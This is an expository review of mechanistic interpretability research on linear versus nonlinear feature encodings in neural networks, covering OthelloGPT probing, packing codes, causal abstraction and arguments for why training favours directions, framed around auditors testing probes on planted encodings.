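# Do planted nonlinear encodings resemble what neural networks learn unaided?

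## What is being compared: directions, nonlinear codes and test models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers use a handful of standard tools to work out what information is carried by the numbers a trained network produces between input and output. To test these tools, some researchers build a network that contains a known piece of information, and sometimes they deliberately store it in a form the tools cannot read. How much the resulting failure matters depends on whether ordinary training ever stores information in the same way. Judging that requires terms for the different ways a network can store information.

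### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this list has 768 numbers for every word or word fragment. We can picture the list as an arrow from the origin in a space with 768 axes, called the *activation space*.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for example that a text is in French. Single neurons, the individual entries in the list of activations, are mostly poor places to look for features. Many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). So researchers usually look for a *direction*, a fixed vector in activation space along which they can read or change the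 feature's strength. A direction generally combines many neurons.

The best-known example comes from the word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the arrow from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a male word's vector gives approximately the vector of its female counterpart. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of one collection of such analogies and fewer than 30% of a larger one.

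A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small network trained to take a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, compress it to 1,000 numbers in one version, and rebuild the record from those numbers. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, reading one word also picks up a little of every other word present, an effect called interference.

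A network can store many linearly readable features in relatively few dimensions when few of the features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at a time, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to store all of them and read each one linearly. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

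A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained to read one chosen property from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues describe its use on OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's were right 99% of the time.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without the researcher choosing a property first. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researcher then inspects the inputs that use a given direction and guesses what it stands for. One such dictionary, for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, contained a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model wrote more about the bridge. This was an *intervention*, a change to an activation made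 to see whether the output moves as predicted. Interventions can give evidence that the network uses a direction, which reading activations alone cannot.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Both tools rely on the idea that features correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, popularized this idea as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or interventions, without testing it.

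The hypothesis is usually stated without specifying whether networks store some or all of their features as directions. In a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith distinguished a weak reading, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong reading, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak reading was already considerable but the strong reading was much more speculative, since finding many linear features does little to show that there are no nonlinear ones. Two years later, Barez and colleagues came to a similar view, treating the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

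How easily the strong form can be refuted depends on its wording. Lee and colleagues restate it as a claim about all features, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Smith's own wording includes "or the vast majority", so refuting it takes evidence about what proportion of features are linear. The weak form is harder still to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and every new model brings a new activation space in which to look for them. Someone who worries about what an audit might miss needs to know the proportion, which a single counterexample can't show.

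### What makes a representation linear

The popular statement of the hypothesis, "features are directions", had a second ambiguity. Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's originators, explained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it combines the claim that each feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number describes it, with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed reserving the word "linear" for the second claim and gave two conditions for it.

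The first is *composition as addition*. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of the vectors each would contribute alone. The second is *intensity as scaling*. A stronger instance of a feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. If **f** is the vector for French and **g** the vector for legal language, a strongly French, mildly legal text might have the activation 3**f** + **g**. A text that is just as French but twice as legal would have 3**f** + 2**g**.

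A feature can meet both conditions and still use more than one direction. Suppose a network represents hues as points around a circle in some plane. Each hue then has its own ray from the origin, and moving outward along the ray makes the colour more strongly present without changing the hue. The colour feature needs two dimensions, but it adds to other features and scales just as a feature with a single direction does.

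Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write this as a formula. The activation for an input *x* is a sum over the features present,

Ψ(*x*) = Σ ρ_f(*x*) · v_f(*x*),

where ρ_f(*x*) is a non-negative number for how strongly feature *f* is present, and v_f(*x*) is a vector of length one inside a subspace that belongs to *f*. The subspace stays fixed while the vector can turn within it as the feature's value changes. If the vector never turns, the formula reduces to the ordinary case of one direction per feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches the same verdict from geometry: an invertible linear map sends lines to lines and *k*-dimensional subspaces to *k*-dimensional subspaces, so features of either sort are compatible with linearity.

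*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a test of irreducibility to avoid counting two unrelated features as one two-dimensional feature. A candidate feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, in the second. Points spread around a circle are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other and both are usually active together.

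Olah thought the claim that features add and scale was much more fundamental than the other. If some features are multidimensional, most interpretability methods need only small changes, but if features do not add and scale, researchers have to revisit basic questions, including how to interpret a network's weights.

Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left it undecided. This condition would add a real requirement, since the storage proof paper shows that linear reading takes more dimensions than storage with an unrestricted decoder. Prieto and colleagues' word network is an example. Every word there has a fixed direction, and the activation is a plain weighted sum. They counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least about half of its variance. In a version with 800 numbers, a linear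 decoder was enough for only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to filter out the interference. Prieto and colleagues call this "non-linear superposition", which can be confusing because the storage itself satisfies both of Olah's conditions. The failure of a linear decoder is therefore weaker evidence of nonlinear storage than it may seem.

### Three classes of encoding

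Olah's two conditions, together with the number of dimensions a feature needs, give three classes.

| Class | What the feature contributes to the activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | One fixed vector, longer when the feature is stronger | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| Linear multidimensional feature | A vector inside a fixed subspace: its direction gives the value, its length the intensity | Weekdays on a circle |
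| Nonlinear code | Nothing that adds and scales in this way | The same-sign rule below |

The simplest nonlinear code uses two numbers, each either 1 or −1, which stand for "yes" when their signs agree and "no" when they differ. The "yes" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are opposite corners of a square, and the "no" points are the other two corners, so no straight line separates the answers. If all four points are equally common, "yes" also has no vector of its own, because the average "yes" and "no" activations are both zero. A small nonlinear network can read the answer easily, but a linear probe does no better than guessing.

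Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single running state, can learn a nonlinear code that nobody planted. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks can store items in the same directions at different scales, and compared this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

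Whether an encoding counts as nonlinear depends on which variable is being read. In OthelloGPT, probes separated "mine" from "yours" almost perfectly, but probes on the same network that had to separate black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time. A stone is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move, which is the same-sign rule again. *Toy Models of Superposition* similarly notes that one can construct nonlinear representations and read them with several layers, but that even these look linear if one accepts more exotic features.

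The classification is still usable if one first specifies the variable. Lee and colleagues would also specify the model, the layer and the data. An auditor usually knows in advance which variable matters. If the auditor wants to know whether a model represents a statement as false, it helps little to learn that the model represents some more unusual property of the statement linearly.

The literature uses these words inconsistently, especially for circular features. The title of Engels and colleagues' paper has led many readers to classify its weekday circles as nonlinear representations. Lee and colleagues list circles and onion codes together as counterexamples to the hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues also cite the circles as evidence against linearity. Engels and colleagues are more careful, explaining in a footnote that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional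 subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Below, *nonlinear code* never includes a circle that adds and scales.

A network that needs only an angle may not need to represent intensity. In that case, the length of the vector carries no information, and the scaling condition has little to test. Such a circle still has a fixed plane to itself, which is what an auditor with linear tools needs, so it stays in the middle class.

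### Why auditors build test models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance which properties are encoded or how. If a probe for a property finds nothing, the property may be absent or encoded in a form the probe cannot read, and the result looks the same either way. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem on a larger scale. Olah describes one trained on Claude whose 13 million features included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city. He guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained unfound, mostly because they are so rare. He had to estimate this from what Claude can say, because there is no list of its true features to check against.

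A *test model* is a network whose features are known in advance. Prieto and colleagues built their word network for this reason. Its features are the words in the input, so they know exactly what it has to store and can check the geometry they find against it. They left the geometry to training, so the result is a *learned encoding* of known content. Other builders also choose the form of the encoding, by setting weights, fixing part of the network or adding a training objective, which makes it a *planted encoding*. Only planting guarantees a nonlinear code to test against, but a planted code can't show what training produces unaided.

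If an auditor plants a variable as a nonlinear code and the standard tools miss it, the tools have a blind spot. Whether the miss also reveals a danger in ordinary models depends on how often ordinary training encodes anything important in a way those tools would miss.

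## Deciding whether an encoding is nonlinear

Researchers know the form of an encoding they planted, but they have to infer the form of a learned one from activations. The usual evidence that an encoding is nonlinear is that a linear probe fails where a more flexible one succeeds. This can be misleading, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable, or the flexible probe may have computed the answer itself. Even if the variable is encoded nonlinearly, the network may never use it. It helps to start with a nonlinear code small enough to work through by hand.

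### A code that packs two numbers into one

An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a formula that stores two numbers, *x* and *y*, each at least 0 and less than 1, in a single number *t*:

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*) / *Z*.

Here *Z* is a whole number the designer chooses, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If *Z* = 4, *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3, then *Zx* is 2.4, which rounds down to 2. Adding *y* gives 2.3, and dividing by 4 gives *t* = 0.575.

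To decode, multiply *t* by 4, which gives 2.3 again. The fractional part, 0.3, is exactly *y*. From the whole part, 2, we know only that *x* was at least 2/4 and less than 3/4. The best guess for *x* is the midpoint, 0.625, which is off by at most 0.125. A larger *Z* would narrow down *x* but squeeze *y* into a smaller range of *t*.

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, *y* repeats the same pattern four times, climbing from 0 almost to 1 and dropping back. So *y* = 0.3 corresponds to four values of *t* (0.075, 0.325, 0.575 and 0.825), depending on *x*. A linear readout of *t* can only multiply it by one constant and add another. To give the same answer at all four values, it must have a slope of zero, and then it gives that answer for every other *y* too. If *x* and *y* are independent and uniformly distributed, the best straight line explains 1/16 of the variance in *y*, about 6%, compared with 88%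 of the variance in *x*.

In this code, *x* breaks Olah's scaling condition because its contribution to *t* goes up in steps. The contribution of *y* is *y*/4, which adds and scales linearly. But a decoder has to identify and remove the contribution of *x* before it can read *y*, because *x* occupies the same direction on a larger scale.

A network cannot compute the jumps in this formula exactly, but it can approximate each one with a steep ramp. Even with ramps 0.1 wide and *Z* as small as 3, *Toy Models of Superposition* found that packing reproduced the two numbers with less error than linear schemes such as keeping one of them or storing their average.

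### Would another variable make the code linear?

Now let *Z* be 24, let *x* be the hour, and let *y* be the fraction of that hour that has passed. Then *t* is the fraction of the day that has passed. A network that stores *t* along a direction represents the time of day linearly, but a researcher who probes it for minutes past the hour will find a nonlinear code. So before calling an encoding nonlinear, researchers should check whether the network stores a closely related variable linearly, because the nonlinearity may come from their choice of variable.

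The best-known case is OthelloGPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move without any information about the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

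A single move in Othello can flip discs on the far side of the board, so it is hard to predict legal moves without keeping track of the position. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. The researchers then trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, which got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

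In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reached a different conclusion after looking at individual neurons. One neuron responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. OthelloGPT predicts both players' moves, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. So the prediction depends on which discs belong to the player about to move.

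A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so its vector switches direction every turn. A linear probe for black therefore has no consistent direction to detect, although it can still tell an occupied square from an empty one. Nanda found that linear probes trained on only odd or only even moves were almost perfect, and worked reasonably well on the remaining moves once their output was flipped.

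Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then measured the difference over all moves:

| Probe | What it had to tell apart | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62% to 75% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 63% to 99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91% to 99.6% |

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" beat the MLP probe for black and white at every layer, which would be strange if the network stored colour nonlinearly. Nanda guessed that the MLP probe had been combining two linear features, whose turn it was and whether the disc was "mine" or "yours", to get the colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and reported that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer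 version of the network.

According to Nanda, Olah predicted before the result was known that the MLP probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. The evidence at the time favoured Wattenberg, so Olah's correct prediction is stronger evidence than another linear feature found after the fact. Still, the result concerns one small network and a game with clean rules, and Nanda called it speculative to extend it to language models.

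This kind of reinterpretation can also go too far, because any code looks linear in terms of a sufficiently contrived variable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational pull between two objects and has a neuron for the square of their distance. The neuron could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, and they suggest that the answer may depend on the observer. A reasonable restriction is to accept a new variable only if one can name it from the task, without having seen the activations, and say what the network would need it for. "Mine" and squared distance meet this restriction, but *t* does not if *x* and *y* are two unrelated quantities.

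Splitting the data, as Nanda did with odd and even moves, is a good way to look for a better variable, but finding a linear readout within each subset doesn't show that the whole encoding is linear. In the packing code, for example, *y* is exactly 4*t* − 2 among inputs with *x* from 0.5 up to 0.75. The stronger test is whether one linear readout works on the pooled data. One linear probe for "mine" works on all moves in OthelloGPT, but no single linear readout recovers the packed *y* across all values of *x*.

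An auditor who had searched OthelloGPT for black discs with linear tools would have missed them, although nobody had planted a nonlinear encoding there. The same tools could have found the two variables that determine a disc's colour: whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. The auditor needed to search for those variables instead of using a new kind of decoder.

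### Is the decoder doing the work?

A flexible probe can succeed by computing a variable that the network never computed. Nanda describes an extreme case, a probe powerful enough to recover the list of moves from the activation and replay the game. Such a probe would be very accurate, but its accuracy would show only that the activation contains the moves.

Li and colleagues had guarded against this by training the same MLP probes on a network with random weights. The error rate stayed around 26%, barely below that of linear probes, so a probe of this size could not work out the board by itself. The control was good, but it only rules out extensive computation by the probe. If Nanda's guess is right, the probe did a simple computation on features that the network had learned in training, which a random network lacks.

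*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem becomes much worse when there is no limit on the decoder. The paper examines *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. In one task, a language model completes a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and stops after "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

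To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher takes the activation for one sentence and converts it into new coordinates with an invertible function, the *alignment map*. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variable, replaces their values with those from a second sentence, converts the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The swap succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap is made to its variable. Training adjusts the map to make as many swaps succeed as possible.

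Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, there is always one that makes every swap succeed, whatever the algorithm and whatever the network. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
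- The layers have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly speaking, these assumptions allow the map to be an enormous lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the activations contain enough information to identify which two inputs went into a swap. Every output is produced by some activation, so the map can send the result of the swap to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. This is possible even if the network has none of the algorithm's intermediate variables.

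Proving that such a map exists does not show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from every stage of training. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map made nearly all swaps succeed at every stage, even before training began, although the model only started to get the task right around step 3,000. This result goes further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that can do the task. With linear maps, success rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

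On a toy task about whether pairs of objects match, every map Sutter and colleagues tried got near 50% of swaps right for one algorithm, which they attributed to the nonlinear map being too small. But on a randomly initialised network for the same task, their most complex map got more than 80% right for another algorithm.

The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that allowing only linear maps assumes the form of the encoding in advance, while allowing any map lets a researcher find almost any variable anywhere. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines whether a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. The linear results on Pythia look like evidence for linear storage, since linear maps found the algorithm roughly when the model could use it. Sutter and colleagues found this argument appealing but could not formalize it.

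The easiest remedy is to test the decoder on a new kind of input. Sutter and colleagues' map failed when they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. An ordinary held-out test set had not exposed the problem because it contained the same names as the training set.

Researchers can also limit the decoder's complexity. The literature on probes describes several methods, such as checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how compactly it can describe the variable. None of these methods determines how much extra accuracy is needed to justify a more complex decoder, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that the probing literature never resolved this question.

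Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the limit from a principle. They prove that if two language models always give the same output scores, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. This difference is a choice of coordinates, so it should not affect what a family of probes can detect. They also require the probes to be simple, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only probes that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

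With this restriction, a probe can decode some of the codes described so far but not others. A degree-2 probe decodes the same-sign rule perfectly, because the product of the two numbers is 1 when their signs agree and −1 when they differ. On the packing code with *Z* = 4, it explains only 6% of the variance in *y*, no more than a straight line does. Even determining whether *y* is above or below one half takes a polynomial of degree 7. A small MLP probe can easily fit the rises and drops, except very close to the jumps.

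The principle itself is also open to question, because the argument about equivalent models applies to the final layer and most probing happens earlier. An MLP probe of fixed size is as unaffected by the choice of coordinates as a polynomial is, and only the particular definition of simplicity excludes it. The ordering by degree may be the more useful part of the result, since it gives an auditor a sensible next step when a linear probe fails. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, across Pythia models of different sizes. But a degree-2 probe multiplies readings together, so on a task like this the probe, rather than the model, may be making the comparison.

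### Does the network use the variable?

Even a modest probe with good controls shows only that information is present. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition, and an intervention can test the other two by setting the state to a wrong value and checking whether the output is wrong in the corresponding way.

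Li and colleagues did this with their MLP probe. They adjusted an activation by gradient descent until the probe reported one square differently. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. So the network was using the information that the probe had found.

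This does not also confirm that the code is nonlinear, because Nanda and colleagues got the same control by adding a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours", with an average of 0.10 errors. For emptying a square, their vectors did better than the nonlinear method, with 0.02 errors against 0.11. Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe computes a separate change for every input, and each of those changes may follow a direction that the probe never makes explicit. A successful intervention therefore shows that the network uses a variable, but it gives evidence about the variable's form only when compared with a simpler intervention.

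If editing a single layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores the variable, because later layers can still draw on unedited information. Both groups had to edit several layers for this reason. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the flipped disc back.

The packing code shows how adding a fixed vector can fail when the encoding really is nonlinear. Suppose we add 0.125 to *t* to raise *y* by 0.5. If *y* starts at 0.3, *t* goes from 0.575 to 0.7, which decodes to *y* = 0.8 and leaves *x* in the same range. But if *y* starts at 0.7, *t* goes from 0.675 to 0.8, which decodes to *y* = 0.2 and moves *x* into the next range. The fixed vector works for half of the inputs and corrupts a second variable in the rest. An auditor who records only the average success on *y* would see a mediocre linear feature and miss the changes in *x* that reveal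 the nonlinear code.

Linear interventions can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which an ordinary language model has one extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but connects to nothing after it. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose an experimenter intervenes along a direction halfway between these two. Replacing the coordinate for "the man" with the one for "the woman" then shifts the number of the verb as well as the gender. If the shift is large enough, the model says "are", which wrongly suggests that it makes verbs agree with gender.

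They then found combinations of this kind in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a feature. A natural follow-up is to check whether the part of the activation that steers the output also varies with the variable on ordinary, unedited inputs. In the example it doesn't, because the direction for verb number is the same for "the man" and "the woman".

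### A decision procedure

1. Fix the variable, the layer and the data, and train a linear probe. Test it on new kinds of input, and train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network for comparison. If it clearly succeeds, there is no case for a nonlinear code of this variable, and what remains is to check by intervention that the network uses it.
2. If the linear probe fails, try a degree-2 probe and then a small MLP probe, with the same controls. If these fail too, the result is undecided.
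3. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, look for related variables that the task would call for, splitting the data to find them. If linear probes can read those variables over the whole of the data, the network probably stores the ingredients linearly and the probe combines them.
4. If no such variables turn up, add a fixed vector for the original variable at several layers and record the effect on other variables as well. If this works cleanly across inputs, the variable probably has a direction of its own, and the linear probe may have failed because of interference from other features.
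5. Call the encoding a nonlinear code in use only if fixed vectors fail or disturb other variables, while an intervention through the nonlinear probe changes the output as predicted on new kinds of input. Even then the verdict covers only the variable, layer and data from step 1.

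## Working out what training prefers: the case for directions

The procedure above checks one variable at a time, and a language model stores far too many variables to check them all this way. An auditor therefore also needs some expectation about what training tends to produce. Different forms of storage may fit the training data equally well, but an architecture and its training procedure have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. There are several arguments that this bias favours directions. Each rests on assumptions that can fail, and one would expect to find nonlinear codes where they do.

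### A linear output step

In its last linear step, a language model scores each word it can produce by taking the inner product of that word's vector with the final activation. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that this step and ordinary training are together enough to line concepts up along directions.

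The analysis uses a simplified model of language in which a list of yes-or-no concepts captures everything relevant about the next word. Each word corresponds to one complete list, and no two words share a list. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so the word could be "king" or "queen". The probability of each possible next word depends only on the concepts that the context settles. Every context has a vector **f**, every word has a vector **g**, and training can change all the vectors freely, as if they were entries in a table.

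In this model, gender has a direction if the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and likewise for every other pair of words that differ only in gender. One route to this result needs only algebra. Softmax divides every probability by the same total, which cancels when we compare two words:

ln [*p*(queen) / *p*(king)] = **f** · (**g**_queen − **g**_king).

Suppose this log-odds is the same for every pair that differs only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open. Then all the steps have the same inner product with each of those context vectors. The steps must therefore be identical within the space that the context vectors span, although they may differ outside it.

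This strong assumption fits a gender concept that is independent of every other concept, but in real text the odds shift with profession, rank and much else. Even with independent concepts the argument is incomplete, because a context that rules out both words gives each a true probability of zero, and the data then do not determine their ratio. If a concept depends directly on *n* others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that its steps lie in a shared subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. With three such dependencies, that subspace can have eight dimensions, so the algebra no longer guarantees a single direction.

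Their main theorem drops the condition on log-odds and relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its error, or *loss*. If a context settles that the next word is female, the correct probability of "king" is zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart. To isolate this effect, Jiang and colleagues consider just two contexts. One settles only that the word is female and has the vector **f**₁, and the other settles only that it is male and has the vector **f**₀. They hold both vectors fixed and train the words. If **Δ** is a pair's step from male to female, the loss is the sum over all pairs of

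exp(−**Δ** · **f**₁) + exp(**Δ** · **f**₀).

The theorem is that all the steps end up pointing the same way. Each step appears only in its own two terms, so every pair is a separate problem. Each problem has the same goal, to find a vector whose inner product is positive with **f**₁ and negative with **f**₀. Many vectors would do, but a known result about gradient descent on losses of this kind shows that it always turns towards the direction that separates the two points by the widest margin.

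For example, if **f**₁ = (1, 0) and **f**₀ = (0, 1), the widest-margin direction is (1, −1). Steps that start at (3, 0) and (0, −3) both turn towards it. This agreement comes from the way gradient descent moves and not from the loss alone, since a step that grew along (2, −1) would also drive the loss to zero.

Jiang and colleagues extend the theorem to training words and contexts together, if the vectors start at right angles and equal lengths. Both versions cover only part of the real training problem, so the simulations are important evidence. On invented languages with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. The concepts in these languages depended on one another only moderately, with all conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In Meta's language model LLaMA-2, vectors for matching concepts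 also aligned better than vectors for different concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

The argument assumes that an inner product reads the vector, which is true only of the final activation. Lee and colleagues object that such theorems cannot justify linear tools in earlier layers. Yet in the experiments they survey, probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle of a network. In one study of a 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey, which counts circles and spirals among them, came from the last layer, where the theory is strongest. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. Perhaps the last layer mostly carries what the model needs to choose one word, while the middle layers carry general properties that many later steps use, but no theorem here establishes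 that.

### Linear readers in the middle layers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for an argument that applies to the middle layers. They start from the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, which keeps one activation for each position in the text. Every layer adds its output to that activation. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head takes a weighted average of the activations across positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the activation at the current position. Nonlinear MLP blocks then process each position separately.

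Once the weights of the average are set, an attention head reads activations linearly, just as the output step does. Saurez and colleagues argue from this as follows:

1. Take a feature that has the same value in several contexts, such as a reference to France, and suppose that some weighted sum of a linear reader's outputs recovers that value.
2. The reader is a matrix, so the weighted sum equals **w** · **h**, where **h** is the activation and **w** is one fixed vector.
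3. Contexts with the same feature value then have the same **w** · **h**, so their activations can differ only at right angles to **w**.
4. Whatever the context, everything the reader receives about the feature lies along **w**.

They also show that a head turns each input direction into one output direction, and that layer normalisation, the rescaling step between layers, maps fixed directions to fixed directions.

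The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature. An auditor is trying to find out whether that is true. The argument is more useful as a reminder that many parts of a transformer read their input linearly. If a head's output has to be linearly readable for the model to do its task, training must put the information along a direction by that point. The argument does not rule out other information that no part of the model has to read linearly.

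An attention head can carry a nonlinear code without damaging it. Suppose one position stores an answer by the same-sign rule, and a head attends only to that position. The head's matrix may turn the square formed by the four points into a parallelogram, but a later MLP block can still decode the answer as long as the matrix doesn't flatten the square.

Averaging can erase a nonlinearly encoded feature. If a head gives equal weight to two "yes" positions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the average is (0, 0). Two "no" positions at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also average to (0, 0), so the answer is lost. If the feature had a direction, the average would preserve its mean strength. Attention therefore favours directions when a head pools information over several positions, but much less when it copies information from one.

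Saurez and colleagues tested how much the reader matters by replacing the linear output step of a two-layer transformer with an MLP. The task was division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The network solved about 95% of new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations solved about 20%, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. In some runs the numbers formed a circle, and there the linear probe succeeded too. So a nonlinear reader allows a nonlinear code but does not always produce one. With the usual linear output, this gap between network and probe could not occur, because the output step is itself a linear probe for the answer.

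This result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' analysis, which assumes a linear output, but it counts against their broader suggestion that learning probabilities produces linear structure as a by-product in any architecture.

Saurez and colleagues also found direct evidence of directions inside attention heads. In LLaMA3-8B, they took the activation for the name of a class and used it as a direction for sorting examples. With no further training, the best head correctly sorted 84% of animals into six classes, such as mammals and birds, and 52% of emotional sentences into six emotions. Guessing would get about 17% right. Choosing the best head inflates these figures. The experiment also tests only for directions, so it supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but has little bearing on the strong form.

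### The cost of packing

A network could store information nonlinearly and convert it before each linear operation that uses it. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives several reasons to doubt that networks do this often. A neuron's first operation is an inner product, so it can pick out a feature represented as a direction in a single step. If the feature is nonlinearly packed with another one, the network has to unpack it first. A neuron that responds more strongly the better its input matches a template also produces a direction without any further step. What a network learns about a direction in one part of activation space can also carry over to other parts, which helps it learn from fewer examples.

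The paper's appendix estimates how many neurons a network would need to store one extra number in one dimension by packing. The network would have to approximate the packing formula with straight segments, using two neurons per segment. Packing and unpacking together would take 12 neurons for each of the *Z* steps in the code, or 36 when *Z* is 3, the point at which packing starts to beat the linear schemes.

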